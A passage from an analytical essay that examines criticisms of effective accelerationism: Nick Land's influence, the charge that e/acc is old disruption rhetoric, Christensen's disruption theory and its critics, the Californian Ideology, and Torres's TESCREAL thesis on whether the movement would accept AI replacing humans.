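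Within e/acc, the charge fits Andreessen far better than Verdon. Palladium describes the problem Land poses as a "Copernican crisis of humanism", meaning that Land removes people from the centre of history much as Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the heavens. Verdon used nearly the same comparison in 2022 when he mocked transhumanists for thinking that the sun goes round the Earth. He does not promise that the process will serve biological humans, so critics who attribute premise 2 to him have to infer it. The philosopher Émile Torres makes the opposite charge, that the movement cares too little about whether humans survive.

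### A different complaint: acceleration without revolution

Mattie Colquhoun objects that e/acc has entirely removed the "revolutionary sentiment" from accelerationism. Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, learned accelerationism largely from Mark Fisher, a former member of the Warwick group. In December 2023, Colquhoun discussed Andreessen's manifesto with the hosts of the philosophy podcast Acid Horizon, in an episode titled *Effective Accelerationism: Nick Land for Tech Bros*. The objection appears in the accompanying post, *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), which, unlike Lê's critique, says little about the future of the species.

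The evidence is a post by Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, who had taken offence at a YouTube video that grouped e/acc with older accelerationisms. Tan replied that e/acc was nonpartisan, had technological optimism at its core, and aimed to create "as much human abundance as possible". He described himself as "a moderate Democrat and centrist". This admission amused Colquhoun, because many of the old accelerationists had thought from the start that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism".

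From about 2008, left-wing writers argued about Land on their blogs. They thought he had described capitalism accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion. Fisher wanted to accelerate specifically the desires that capitalism creates but cannot satisfy, not "any or everything in capitalism" in the hope that it would collapse. The desire for free time is a plausible example, since automation could let people work less, but firms and wages still depend on people working. Land disagreed with these writers because he admired capitalism and believed that it had a monopoly on desire. So the left accelerationists always had to explain how their progress would differ from ordinary capitalist development, and Colquhoun quotes the theorist Simon O'Sullivan's remark that they had trouble doing it. Colquhoun thinks e/acc's supporters do not even try to explain how theirs would differ.

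One post by one investor is weak evidence for the politics of a movement. The label "centrist" also fits poorly now that Verdon and others close to e/acc have sided with Donald Trump, and Verdon's wish for competing network states is hardly moderate. But the substance of the complaint doesn't depend on the label. Neither Verdon nor Andreessen wants to move beyond capitalism, so a reader who thinks that was the aim of accelerationism won't find that aim in their texts.

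Colquhoun and Lê would want different changes to e/acc. If its supporters said they no longer cared what became of humanity, Lê would have to grant that they had come closer to Land, but Colquhoun would be no happier. Colquhoun might be interested if they said they wanted the machines under common ownership for everyone's benefit, though Lê could then repeat his objection almost word for word.

### Whether unfaithfulness to Land matters

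Even if the charge is correct as intellectual history, Andreessen can accept it without giving up anything he cares about, because his belief that markets serve people does not depend on Land's agreement. Premise 1 is also doubtful as a claim about accelerationism in general. The left-wing programme of Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, in which technology would free people from work, is about as human-centred as Andreessen's. If wanting machines to serve people disqualifies e/acc from being called accelerationist, it disqualifies their programme too.

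Accelerationists have long accused one another, including Land, of humanism. In an earlier paper for the journal Cosmos and History, Lê describes how the philosopher Ray Brassier adopted Land's use of death to challenge human-centred thought but tried to rid it of "humanist political remnants". Brassier based the argument instead on the eventual end of the solar system, which no political process can affect. Colquhoun once tried to find a place in accelerationism for a kind of Stoic human subject, and recalls that other accelerationists mostly rejected the attempt as "a humanism that wasn't posthumanist enough". Someone in such a debate always takes a less human-centred position. Land is less human-centred than Andreessen, but that does little to show which of them is right.

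Even the contrast between Land and Silicon Valley can look overstated. *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile in Compact, recalls his appearance about thirty years ago in the television series *Visions of Heaven and Hell*, where he said that technology was decentralising and flattening social structures. Mainstream technology commentators were saying much the same there and in Wired. Land has also rejected the story that a wild idea of his travelled to California. He told Compact, in remarks that d'Ancona quotes, that the direction of travel "is completely the other way". If so, e/acc's optimism may come from an older Californian tradition, and only some of its terms from Land.

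The objection would be stronger as a claim that Land is right about where capitalism is heading and Andreessen is wrong. That mistake would matter much more than one about the history of the word "accelerationism".

### How good is Land's forecast?

Land's theory is teleological, which means that it explains events by the end towards which they lead. Many philosophers and scientists distrust such explanations, and in Land's case a particular difficulty is that a process that feeds on its own results will grow whether or not it has an aim. A forest fire also "grows in order to grow", in the sense that its heat dries out the next trees, and it stops when it runs out of trees. Feedback can explain the speed of capitalism, but it doesn't show that capitalism ends in superintelligence or anywhere else in particular. *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, another essay in Compact, classes Land's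 view as a form of historical determinism with a final moment built into it. It also identifies the assumption on which the view most depends, which is that capitalism absorbs every attempt to direct the process elsewhere.

Land is less certain of this than his admirers and critics tend to suggest. Lê put a very confident version of the view to him, in which capitalism is necessary for any goal-directed intelligence, so politics cannot threaten it. Land sympathised, but objected that anyone who believes capitalism must win at some cosmic level, because it is the only thing that makes sense, is "in some sense deluded".

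His reasons were historical. Following an idea that Deleuze and Guattari took from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, he suggested that human societies have generally worked to keep capitalism from breaking out, and that a society has failed when capitalism does. The city states of northern Italy failed to contain it because they could not coordinate. An engineer whom one city turned away could sell an invention to its rival, giving the rival an advantage. China, in Land's view, was "stupendously good" at stopping capitalism for centuries, and he fears that it would do so again if it ever dominated the world without competitors. He also complained that societies everywhere treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them.

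This complaint counts against the means-ends reversal as a description of the present. If governments and households still take a large share of what the machine produces and use it for their own purposes, the means have not yet become the end. Land deplores this arrangement, while Andreessen approves of at least part of it, since he says markets pay for the welfare state.

Land stood by his forecast. When Lê replied that politics can speed capitalism up or slow it down but cannot change its destination, Land told him he had it "exactly right". Land compared the problem of reconciling a fixed destination with real political choices to the one Calvinists face in believing both that God has ordained everything and that people act, and he admitted that nobody has resolved it. Capitalism has already won from the perspective of providence, but from that of the agents, "maybe the plan will not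 work". Land thinks the providential perspective is stronger, but he gave Lê no argument that would persuade someone who started from the other.

These doubts are also a problem for e/acc. Verdon's case relies on the claim that top-down control of the system will fail in the long run. Land has thought about the matter for longer and would like the claim to be true, but he believes that a sufficiently united society could contain capitalism for a very long time. Such a society could perhaps also direct capitalism towards human purposes. Someone who wanted the machines to work for us, as Andreessen says they do, might then look to the kind of regulation that he regards as an enemy.

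The charge contains a good objection that does not depend on Land's metaphysics. Verdon and Andreessen both describe the market as an intelligence that no planner can match, and both want to make it far more powerful. Andreessen adds that it serves us, but if nobody can steer it, he needs to explain why it would continue to. His answer is that people are its workers and customers, and that comparative advantage will always leave them something worth selling. Comparative advantage does ensure gains from trade, but it does not keep wages above any particular level, and people who earn little do not remain important customers for long unless they own something. Many AI safety researchers who have no interest in Land have a similar worry. The objection shows a gap in Andreessen's argument, though he may be able to fill it.

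### What Land thinks of e/acc

Accounts of the movement often report that Land has expressed support for it. This is plausible, but no primary source for an endorsement has come to light. Ali Breland's Mother Jones article, the most likely place to find one, presents Land as a forerunner of e/acc and describes his turn to the far right. According to the abstract of the printed version, *Merchants of Death*, e/acc's current proponents distance themselves from him, but this does not show what he thinks of the movement. He does not mention e/acc by name in the Spectator interview or in the second part of his conversation with Lê, and The New Yorker does not quote him on it.

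Land's comments to Lê about communists suggest that he would have no reason to reject e/acc, though he has not said so. A writer known as Jehu, and some people around the American Communist Party, want to push on in the direction of the market because they expect capitalism to make human labour obsolete and leave everyone with free time. Land has "lots of theoretical quibbles" with that, but he said that if they recommend accelerating, "then I'm your brother", even though they expect a different outcome. He keeps the word "anti-capitalist" for people who want to slow the process down. E/acc's supporters also want to accelerate, and in his view they are mistaken only about where it will lead.

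His behaviour in San Francisco suggests the same. Richard Craib, the founder of Numerai, a hedge fund that uses AI to make its trades, had flown him in from Shanghai, and Land spent the week meeting people in the industry. Land was thrilled, and told the audience, "Everyone seems to be doing amazing things." Craib said that Land was especially taken with Numerai's chief data officer, who was working as hard as he could to replace himself with AI.

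Yet he describes what these people are doing in terms that few e/acc supporters would use to promote it. "The acceleration isn't progress," he told Sobchak, calling it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He said optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply. The only agency he leaves to people is "alignment", which for him means listening to what is happening and cooperating with it, almost the reverse of what AI researchers mean by the word. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he said. Verdon gave much the same advice in 2022, except that he expected civilisation to flourish as a result.

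## The charge from technology critics: old disruption rhetoric under a new name

Mattie Colquhoun, who criticised e/acc from inside accelerationism, also dismissed it on Xenogothic as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Several writers on the technology industry largely agree, though they don't care whether e/acc is faithful to Nick Land. They think its supporters have found a grand justification for releasing products fast and dealing with any damage later, which technology companies wanted to do anyway.

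### The critics' case

Molly White wrote her essay in Citation Needed shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then took him back. Some commentators described the affair as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted caution, and effective accelerationists, who wanted speed. White calls this framing a trap. Both groups assume that a superhuman AI is close, and people arguing about whether it will kill everyone or cure every disease are easily distracted from the harm AI does now. Her examples are the hidden labour behind AI systems, biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights.

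White mainly objects that either philosophy can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can defend taking a job with a weapons maker by promising to donate the salary. An effective accelerationist can defend almost any product by appealing to the hypothetical benefits of faster progress. White asks where the former billionaires are who adopted one of these philosophies and decided their fortune was indefensible. She grants that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, which makes her question harder for e/acc, whose supporters think the generous use of money is to invest it. She also suspects that the thermodynamics in e/acc is meant to win over technical people, who tend to trust anything that sounds scientific.

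White thinks Andreessen "wants to go back", despite the futuristic language of his manifesto. By 2023 technology workers were organising, his firm's bets on cryptocurrency had hurt its reputation, and legislators regretted having been so lenient with the industry. She thinks he misses the years when the public revered founders and he could make enormous profits with almost no obstacles, and that e/acc as a whole shares this nostalgia.

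Ali Breland, in Mother Jones (2024), cites Brookings Institution polling in which Americans lost more confidence in Amazon, Facebook and Google between 2018 and 2021 than in any other major institution. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, executives and investors were surprised that ordinary people enjoyed it. Breland calls e/acc a form of "denial and bargaining" after this loss of public favor. Nadia Asparouhova, who defends the movement, gives nearly the same account of its origins, but describes engineers regaining their confidence. She and Breland disagree mostly about how far the public was right.

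Breland also has a more mundane explanation for the label's popularity. Adding "e/acc" to a display name signals to possible employers and investors that the person is slightly transgressive and understands the industry. Maxwell Foley, who contributes to the group newsletter Harmless AI, told Breland that many people in technology treat philosophical concepts "almost as toys", and Silicon Valley had already used Stoicism and rationalism in a similar way. The software engineer Thomas Murphy called e/acc "Nick Land diluted for LinkedIn". Land himself seems not to mind. His interviews leave the question open, but Breland quotes an August 2023 post in which he wrote "I like e/acc", and adds that Land has acknowledged that his approval risks "cursing" the movement.

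Breland finds two premises in e/acc's philosophy, that the physical world tends inevitably towards growth and that more intelligence and consciousness are always good. He thinks supporters commit the naturalistic fallacy when they infer from the first that growth is good. People are also naturally disposed to some disgusting behaviour, and anyone who bases moral judgements on what is natural has no grounds for rejecting it. Breland adds that e/acc has no measure of a better world, so whatever future the technology companies deliver counts as the right one. Verdon has since adopted energy use as a measure, but a civilisation's total energy use doesn't show who gets the energy.

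Munger responded the day after Andreessen published the manifesto and mostly refused to debate it, treating it as a text written to produce an effect. In Munger's view, Andreessen wants clever students to become engineers and founders, at a time when the popularity of effective altruism at elite universities had shaken venture capitalists, and he wants to prevent any regulation of AI. Munger sees nothing more to the manifesto and calls it "super boring."

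Munger questions one sentence, in which Andreessen calls for deliberate acceleration "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that technological progress speeds itself up. If this is a law of nature, Munger asks, why does it need people to fulfil it? And if it is a human law, who passed it, and can we overturn it? Andreessen could reply that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, also held only because engineers kept working at it. But a pattern that lasts only as long as people keep it up cannot show that they have no choice.

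Munger's argument about social media is more persuasive than his remarks about Andreessen's motives, because it would hold even if nobody had invested in AI. Twenty years ago, he writes, people could choose whether to use social media. Then, as with the car, everyone had to use it, and banning it today would itself be an intolerably rapid change. He expects the same to happen with AI, so people who want to be free to avoid it in ten years will have to act together now. He proposes banning chatbots from using first-person pronouns, partly to show that a society can still make such decisions. A defender could reply that it is also hard to live without electricity, and few people regret that.

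Munger's title, *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, weakens his case. He explains that he does not mean white supremacist violence, and that accelerationists violate what the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset called the "right to continuity". A venture capitalist who publishes an essay is not doing anything like terrorism in the ordinary sense, and readers who stop at the title will miss his argument about choice.

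### What "disruption" originally meant

"Disruption" had a narrower meaning before it became a slogan. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, introduced the theory of disruptive innovation in 1995 and developed it in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He wanted to explain why respected, well-managed companies fail, and he worked mainly from the history of the hard disk industry. In outline, the theory runs as follows:

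1. Established firms improve their products year after year, mostly for their more demanding and profitable customers.
2. The improvements outrun what most customers can use. In 1983 typists had to pause while their computers caught up with them, but later chips were far faster than most people needed.
3. A newcomer offers a product that is worse by the usual measure but simpler, cheaper and more convenient, and sells it to people whom the established firms neglect. Those firms could respond, but their budgets and best customers pull them the other way.
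4. The newcomer's product improves until it takes over the main market, and the established firms flounder.

Disruption theory is about competition between companies. It predicts that customers will get cheaper, more convenient products, but not whether workers or the public will be better off. Christensen helped stretch the theory when he and his associates proposed disruption as a way to think about poverty, illiteracy and unemployment. He later complained that people would "twist it, and use it to justify whatever they wanted to do". In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) wrote that the theory had been widely misunderstood. They objected that calling every upheaval in an industry disruptive is "much too broad a usage" (quoted in ACS's *Uber Actually Fails Disruption Theory*). Fortune (2015) reported that they did not consider even Uber disruptive,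 although it was the example most people would have given.

The best-known attack on disruption theory is the historian Jill Lepore's New Yorker essay *The Disruption Machine* (2014). In the late 1980s, Lepore had worked as a temp at failing technology companies near MIT, documenting equipment that was obsolete before the manuals were printed. She describes disruption as the latest in a series of secular theories of history, after progress in the eighteenth century, evolution in the nineteenth, and growth and then innovation in the twentieth. She thinks it owes more to fear of collapse than to evidence.

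Lepore also accuses disruption's advocates of circular reasoning, in a passage that Longreads' *Which Kind of Failure Are You* (2014) highlighted. By their logic, an established company that fails must have failed to disrupt, and one that succeeds just hasn't failed yet. A startup's failure also confirms the theory, because disruption is supposed to produce many failures.

Lepore also disputes Christensen's evidence. He had presented the disk maker Seagate as a company that moved too slowly to 3.5-inch drives. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her reply that Seagate's sales doubled between 1989 and 1990, and that in 1997 it was the industry's largest company. But EdSurge's *Disputing the Theory Behind Disruptive Innovation* (2014) quotes Slate's Will Oremus, who pointed out that her counterexamples were as cherry-picked as Christensen's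 examples, so neither set proved much.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tried to get past this exchange of anecdotes in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. They questioned one or more experts on each of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used to illustrate the theory. To avoid leading the experts, they mentioned disruption only at the end of each conversation. The experts doubted that established firms had been on any real path of improvement in 31% of the cases, and that they had the ability to respond in 39%. In 38%, the established firms did not flounder. The experts most often rejected the claim that products outrun what customers need, doing so in 78% of the cases. One expert, asked whether surgery had become too good for its patients, wondered if that would mean "too little risk of death."

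Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, fitted all four elements. The experts may have misjudged a few cases, but a few random errors would not change the finding that the theory fails to describe what usually happens, especially since its own proponents chose the sample. King and Baatartogtokh still recommend the theory to managers as a warning against complacency. One of their experts also agreed with Christensen that Seagate had overlooked the smaller drives and temporarily lost its lead.

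One alternative explanation, which applied to at least 40% of the cases, was that changing conditions had given large firms a greater advantage, so that only a few companies could survive. In online bookselling, for example, costs per sale fell as sales rose, and whoever got ahead early was likely to take the market. In markets like this one, a small company that brings down a dominant one becomes dominant itself, which the image of the disruptor as a rebel leaves out.

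None of this refutes Verdon, whose claims are about civilisations rather than disk drives, but Lepore's point about circularity also applies to his slogan "Accelerate or die". If every society that declines must have stopped adapting, and every society that lasts must have adapted, no historical evidence could count against the slogan. Verdon could avoid this circularity by using his energy measure to predict which societies are accelerating enough to survive.

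### The Californian Ideology

Critics described an outlook like e/acc's long before e/acc existed. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a faith that combined the bohemian culture of San Francisco with the technology companies of Silicon Valley. Its believers expected new information technology to free everyone and create a digital utopia in which "everybody will be both hip and rich". In the left-wing version, people would speak without censorship and share what they knew in an electronic agora, or public square, while in the right-wing version, entrepreneurs in an electronic marketplace would outgrow the state. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology appealed to people because it let them believe in both futures without criticising either.

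"The Californian Ideology" also identifies the philosophy's audience as a "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and other skilled technical workers. They were well paid and had considerable freedom at work, but depended on contracts that might not be renewed. They could not challenge the market and resented being told what to do, so a philosophy that blamed the government for most obstacles suited them well. The anonymous employees of large technology companies who gathered around Verdon during the pandemic closely match this description.

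Barbrook and Cameron objected mainly that the history was wrong. The British government paid £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, an early mechanical computer. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. For its first twenty years the internet depended almost entirely on federal money. When Japanese companies threatened the American microchip market, California's libertarian computer capitalists joined a state-sponsored cartel without qualms. Amateurs also contributed, inventing the personal computer because they wanted cheap machines of their own. Barbrook and Cameron concluded that the real choice was between kinds of mixed economy. Breland makes the same complaint about e/acc, naming the internet, GPS and email as innovations that began with government investment.

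*The Californian Ideology* is much better evidence of what a few prominent enthusiasts published than of what engineers believed. In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, an interview with Schneider (2023), Barbrook said that he and Cameron did no research in the Bay Area for the essay and worked from books, the internet and the magazine *Wired*. Barbrook thinks the ideology "reproduces itself again" around each new technology, and gave crypto and AI as the current examples.

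Breland draws the connection to e/acc directly and calls the movement "more insidious and brazen" than its predecessor. Munger thinks the hippie half has largely disappeared. That may be true of Andreessen, but it is less true of Verdon, who wants AI to be widely owned, an idea quite close to the electronic agora.

### The texts compared

Andreessen's essays of 2011 and 2020 and his 2023 manifesto are less alike than White suggests by listing them together, as if each expressed the same views a little more clearly.

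In his Wall Street Journal essay *Why Software Is Eating the World*, Andreessen (2011) argued that the new internet companies were not another bubble. He predicted that software would disrupt many more industries over the next ten years, and that new Silicon Valley companies would do most of the disrupting. His most dramatic example was the bookseller Borders, which handed its online business to Amazon in 2001 because it thought internet sales were unimportant. He disclosed that his firm had invested in several of the companies he praised. He also called them "highly defensible", meaning hard for rivals to displace, although he would later count monopolies among his enemies.

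Among the success stories in his 2011 essay, Andreessen admitted that many workers would be "stranded on the wrong side of software-based disruption" and might never work in their fields again. He saw no remedy but education. He hardly presented the government as an obstacle, and he credited America's success partly to its research universities and "reliable business and contract law".

Nine years later, in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, his mood had changed. In *It's Time to Build*, Andreessen (2020) wrote that every Western institution had been unprepared. He blamed a lack of desire and will, inertia, and regulatory capture rather than any one party or government. *I read the essay*, a reply calling for more research funding, reproduces that passage. *It's time to build*, a blog post that borrows his title, quotes his point that computers and televisions get cheaper because we build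 so many, while housing, schools and hospitals get more expensive because we don't. Andreessen also challenged defenders of the public sector to prove that it could build better hospitals, schools and housing, and to "commit the public sector fully to the future". Gruber (2020) found the essay inspiring and was baffled that anyone thought it controversial.

By 2023 Andreessen was writing about enemies and a "mass demoralization campaign", and 404 Media headlined its article *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. The table compares the three essays with Verdon's notes and the beliefs that Barbrook and Cameron described.

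| Text | Inevitability | Regulation | Who benefits | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian Ideology, as described by Barbrook and Cameron, 1995 | New technology will bring freedom by itself | Rebounds on those who defy "the primary laws of nature" | Everyone, in theory; the "virtual class", according to the critics | Big government |
| Andreessen, 2011 | A broad shift is under way, but each company must prove its worth | Barely mentioned; praise for contract law | The American economy, though some workers lose their fields | Doubters in the stock market; slow incumbents |
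| Andreessen, 2020 | None; people have to choose to build | Captured by incumbents; the public sector should compete | Families who need housing, schools and hospitals | Western institutions in general; inertia |
| Verdon's notes, 2022 | Physics favours growth, and central control fails in the long run | Unpredictable in its effects; makes society uniform | Civilisation and intelligence in any physical form | Central planners; human-centred thinking |
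| Andreessen's manifesto, 2023 | A law of progress that people must help to fulfil | A cause of avoidable deaths when it slows AI | Everyone, through cheaper goods, better work and cures | Bad ideas, such as "tech ethics" and "risk management" |

Much of the repetition that critics complain about is real. In 1995, as in 2022, believers treated the market as part of nature and government control as a foolish attempt to resist it. Barbrook and Cameron report that the executive editor of Wired thought the invisible hand and Darwinian evolution were the same thing, which is close to the middle steps of Verdon's argument. Every text also promises wide benefits from innovation, and most say private companies will deliver that innovation.

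But the 2020 essay doesn't fit the pattern. In it, Andreessen did not treat progress as inevitable, and he wanted the state to build more as well as interfere less. The essay is good evidence for Asparouhova's claim that some people who moved on from disruption acquired concrete goals. White's summary, "Same as it always was", therefore describes the industry's rhetoric better than it describes Andreessen. Her suggestion that he wants to go back is well supported. In 2011 his chief opponents were investors who thought technology shares were overpriced, and he answered them cheerfully, with revenue figures, whereas in 2023 he was answering people who doubted that the industry was good for anyone.

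By then he had dropped the stranded workers from his argument and appealed to comparative advantage instead. A critic could build a stronger case on this change than on any similarity between the essays.

### What e/acc adds

Supporters can fairly say that nobody in 1995 was deriving economic policy from thermodynamics. Appeals to nature were common, but Verdon relied on Jeremy England's hypothesis, which physicists can test. The hypothesis may not support his conclusions, but by relying on it he took the risk that experiments would prove him wrong, which Wired's editors did not.

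The idea that machines will succeed humans is older than e/acc, which gave it a name that people were willing to put in their profiles. Before e/acc existed, Barbrook and Cameron mocked the Extropians for dreaming of abandoning the "wetware" of the human body to become living machines. Some e/acc supporters proudly compare their movement to these earlier optimists. Breland retells a story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, in which Musk warned Google's co-founder Larry Page in 2013 that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that this would just be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist" for minding. Beff Jezos has since praised Page as possibly "the most e/acc-aligned tech founder".

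The larger scale changes the old rhetoric more than critics tend to notice. In Christensen's theory, the incumbent that must adapt or fail is a company, and its customers survive to use the replacement. Verdon applies similar reasoning to species and their offshoots, which makes humanity the incumbent, as Borders was in bookselling. Someone can consistently want new firms to replace old ones without wanting the same for people, because we value companies mostly for what they do for us but value people for other reasons too.

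E/acc's opponents are new as well. The believers of 1995 argued with governments, and Andreessen in 2011 argued with stock market investors. The people e/acc calls "decels" include many AI researchers and heads of laboratories, who work in the same industry as Verdon and often expect AI to become as powerful as he does. A disruptor could dismiss an anxious bookseller as defending an old business, but that reply doesn't work against people who build AI and are worried about it.

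Land is perhaps the strangest addition. Breland quotes a 2012 passage in which Maya Kronic, a philosopher who crossed paths with Land at Warwick, called one of his essays a "nihilistic riposte" to the optimism of Wired. E/acc combines Land's vocabulary with Wired's optimism.

### Whether it matters that the claims are old

Even if the critics are right that e/acc mostly repeats older claims, those claims may still be true and worth repeating. The critics' own argument is nearly thirty years older than the movement's fame, and its age doesn't make it wrong either. Andreessen's 2011 forecast, for example, would have been largely correct even if he had copied it, because software companies did take over much of retail, music and television.

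Repeating an old promise does count against an argument when we can check how the promise turned out. In the 1990s, Newt Gingrich and the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, whom Barbrook and Cameron quote, predicted that technology would turn one natural monopoly after another into a market where "competition is the rule". Instead, as Noys (2025) observes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Google, Amazon and a few other corporations came to dominate the internet. Andreessen repeats the prediction when he trusts markets to prevent monopolies, and he needs to explain why it should turn out better this time. This objection is much stronger than the complaint that his ideas are not new, and White's and Munger's essays would have been better if they had made it.

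Benjamin Noys, who gave accelerationism its current name, says it has returned to "the upper levels of the corporate world" as e/acc. He notes that vast companies that are practically living minds, part of the nightmare in William Gibson's science fiction, have become the promise of a radical new future in e/acc.

Noys bases his warning on Italian Futurism, an early twentieth-century art movement that celebrated speed and machines. The Futurists disagreed about politics, but he thinks they shared an outlook that "turns technology from a social reality into a mythic force". People who see technology this way stop asking who controls it, and their only remaining solution is to merge with it, which Noys does not consider a solution. He is criticizing accelerationism as a whole, and e/acc only by implication. But Andreessen made the comparison with Futurism easy by reworking a line of Marinetti's,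 and Verdon expects some people to merge with machines.

Verdon wants to spread control as widely as possible. Noys could reply that somebody will own the companies and the computers in the meantime, and that calling the process natural makes the owners harder to see. Munger makes much the same point by asking who passed the law.

Barbrook and Cameron's example of the alternative was Minitel, an online network run by the French state telephone company. The company launched it in 1981 and gave free terminals to anyone who would do without a paper directory. Millions of people used it to book tickets, chat and organise politically, years before most Americans had heard of the internet. By 1995 its technology was out of date, and Barbrook conceded to Schneider that getting Europe's national telephone monopolies to build a common version would have been very difficult.

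## Does e/acc put human beings first?

Vincent Lê criticizes e/acc for caring too much about people, whereas Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, thinks it cares so little that it would accept our replacement. Torres made this case in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in December 2023. Ellen Huet, writing for Bloomberg around the same time, also found some of the movement's ideas unsettling, especially Verdon's post-humanism and the thought that natural selection could lead AI to replace us as the dominant species.

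Both sets of critics can quote e/acc accurately. Torres quotes Verdon saying that the movement aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole". People who worry about existential risk usually mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Verdon's version protects humans much less, since life as a whole could thrive without them. But Torres also quotes Verdon and his colleagues promising to "increase human flourishing" through a growing population and economy, and a critic who thinks e/acc is secretly humanist could use that passage just as easily.

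### Whether supporters welcome replacement

Writing as Beff Jezos, Verdon often sounded as if he did not put human beings first. He told his rivals in one post that they claimed to be building a god "in the human image", while e/acc was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us" (quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, 2024). The post is partly a joke, and Verdon has since admitted that he took extreme positions online for effect.

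An essayist in Palladium asked accelerationists this question directly and got two kinds of answer. The naive optimists said that technology had always been good and that AI would be the best technology of all, and they didn't seem very curious about whether this was true. The "honest extinctionists" thought that people had benefited from technology only because they had a monopoly on intelligence. They expected AI to end that monopoly and thought we might as well accelerate into it. These were only one writer's conversations, but they suggest that critics disagree because some have met the optimists and others the extinctionists.

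The second attitude has reached people far more powerful than the early Twitter accounts. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species. A bootloader normally stays on the computer afterwards, so the metaphor is compatible with our survival, though hardly with our staying in charge. Musk does not speak for e/acc, but Verdon had told Hsu that Musk's pitch for SpaceX was "straight up e/acc gospel". In 2013, if the story Breland retells is right, Musk himself objected when Larry Page seemed relaxed about machines succeeding us.

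### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres thinks e/acc's attitude to humanity has a family history. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as a single tradition:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, its optimistic free-market branch.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that technological change will soon become fast enough to begin a new epoch.
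- Cosmism, whose modern followers want to spread into space and re-engineer whole galaxies.
- Rationalism, the online community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that our effect on the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

In the Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and supports the claim that the movements share an origin mainly by pointing to people who belonged to several of them. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel all used the Extropians' mailing list in its early years. Goertzel later founded modern cosmism and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine about as capable as a person across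 most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky founded Rationalism and, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, started the Singularity Summit, where Bostrom and Goertzel both spoke.

This is good evidence, because it shows how ideas could pass between people who knew one another. For e/acc, Torres relies much more on resemblance. Verdon named his company Extropic, using a word that the Extropians had made popular. He has said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI causes deaths is close to the Extropians' "proactionary principle", that we should count the harm of not creating a technology. Giulio Prisco, a cosmist, saw e/acc as a new instance of the same spirit.

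The company's name is unlikely to be a coincidence. The other resemblances are weaker evidence of influence, since people can arrive at similar hopes through science fiction or physics. Torres also traces e/acc's "technocapital singularity" to singularitarianism, but Land was using the phrase in 1994, and Verdon credits Land in his notes. E/acc probably has at least two sources, which may be why critics who know only one of them describe it so differently.

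Torres is most convincing about Verdon's attempt to distance himself from transhumanists. Verdon wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism", but many transhumanists have no such allegiance either. The philosopher Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, writes that keeping humanity for ever as it is now "may also squander our legacy". Bostrom thinks that never being able to transform human nature might be an existential catastrophe. He also thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines that weren't conscious replaced us, which implies that conscious replacements would be different. In an appendix, Ord even extends the Kardashev scale, Verdon's favourite measure of civilisation, to cover the energy of the entire universe. On whether our successors must be human, Verdon is much closer to the people he calls doomers than he admits.

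Torres therefore calls the quarrel between e/acc and longtermism a family dispute. On an imaginary map five feet across, Torres would place the two about an inch apart and both three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers. The small difference between them still matters a good deal, because it includes their disagreement about whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

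Critics of the acronym TESCREAL have mostly objected that it lumps together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that it can help outsiders see what both sides of an argument take for granted. Andreessen and Yudkowsky want opposite things from AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, and that intelligences descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats the shared premises of a debate as a creed that all its participants accept. Many effective altruists who worry about AI have no interest in transhumanism. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), AI safety researchers make a similar reply, and some add that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the early advocates of doing so believed.

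Brennan's distinction also limits what we can infer about e/acc from the TESCREAL thesis. Someone can believe that minds need not be biological without holding any particular view of what should happen to biological minds. Yudkowsky holds this belief and wants AI research to stop so that AI doesn't kill us. Andreessen, on Brennan's account, holds it too and expects the machines to work for us. E/acc could therefore descend directly from transhumanism and still put human beings first.

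### Four questions for the texts

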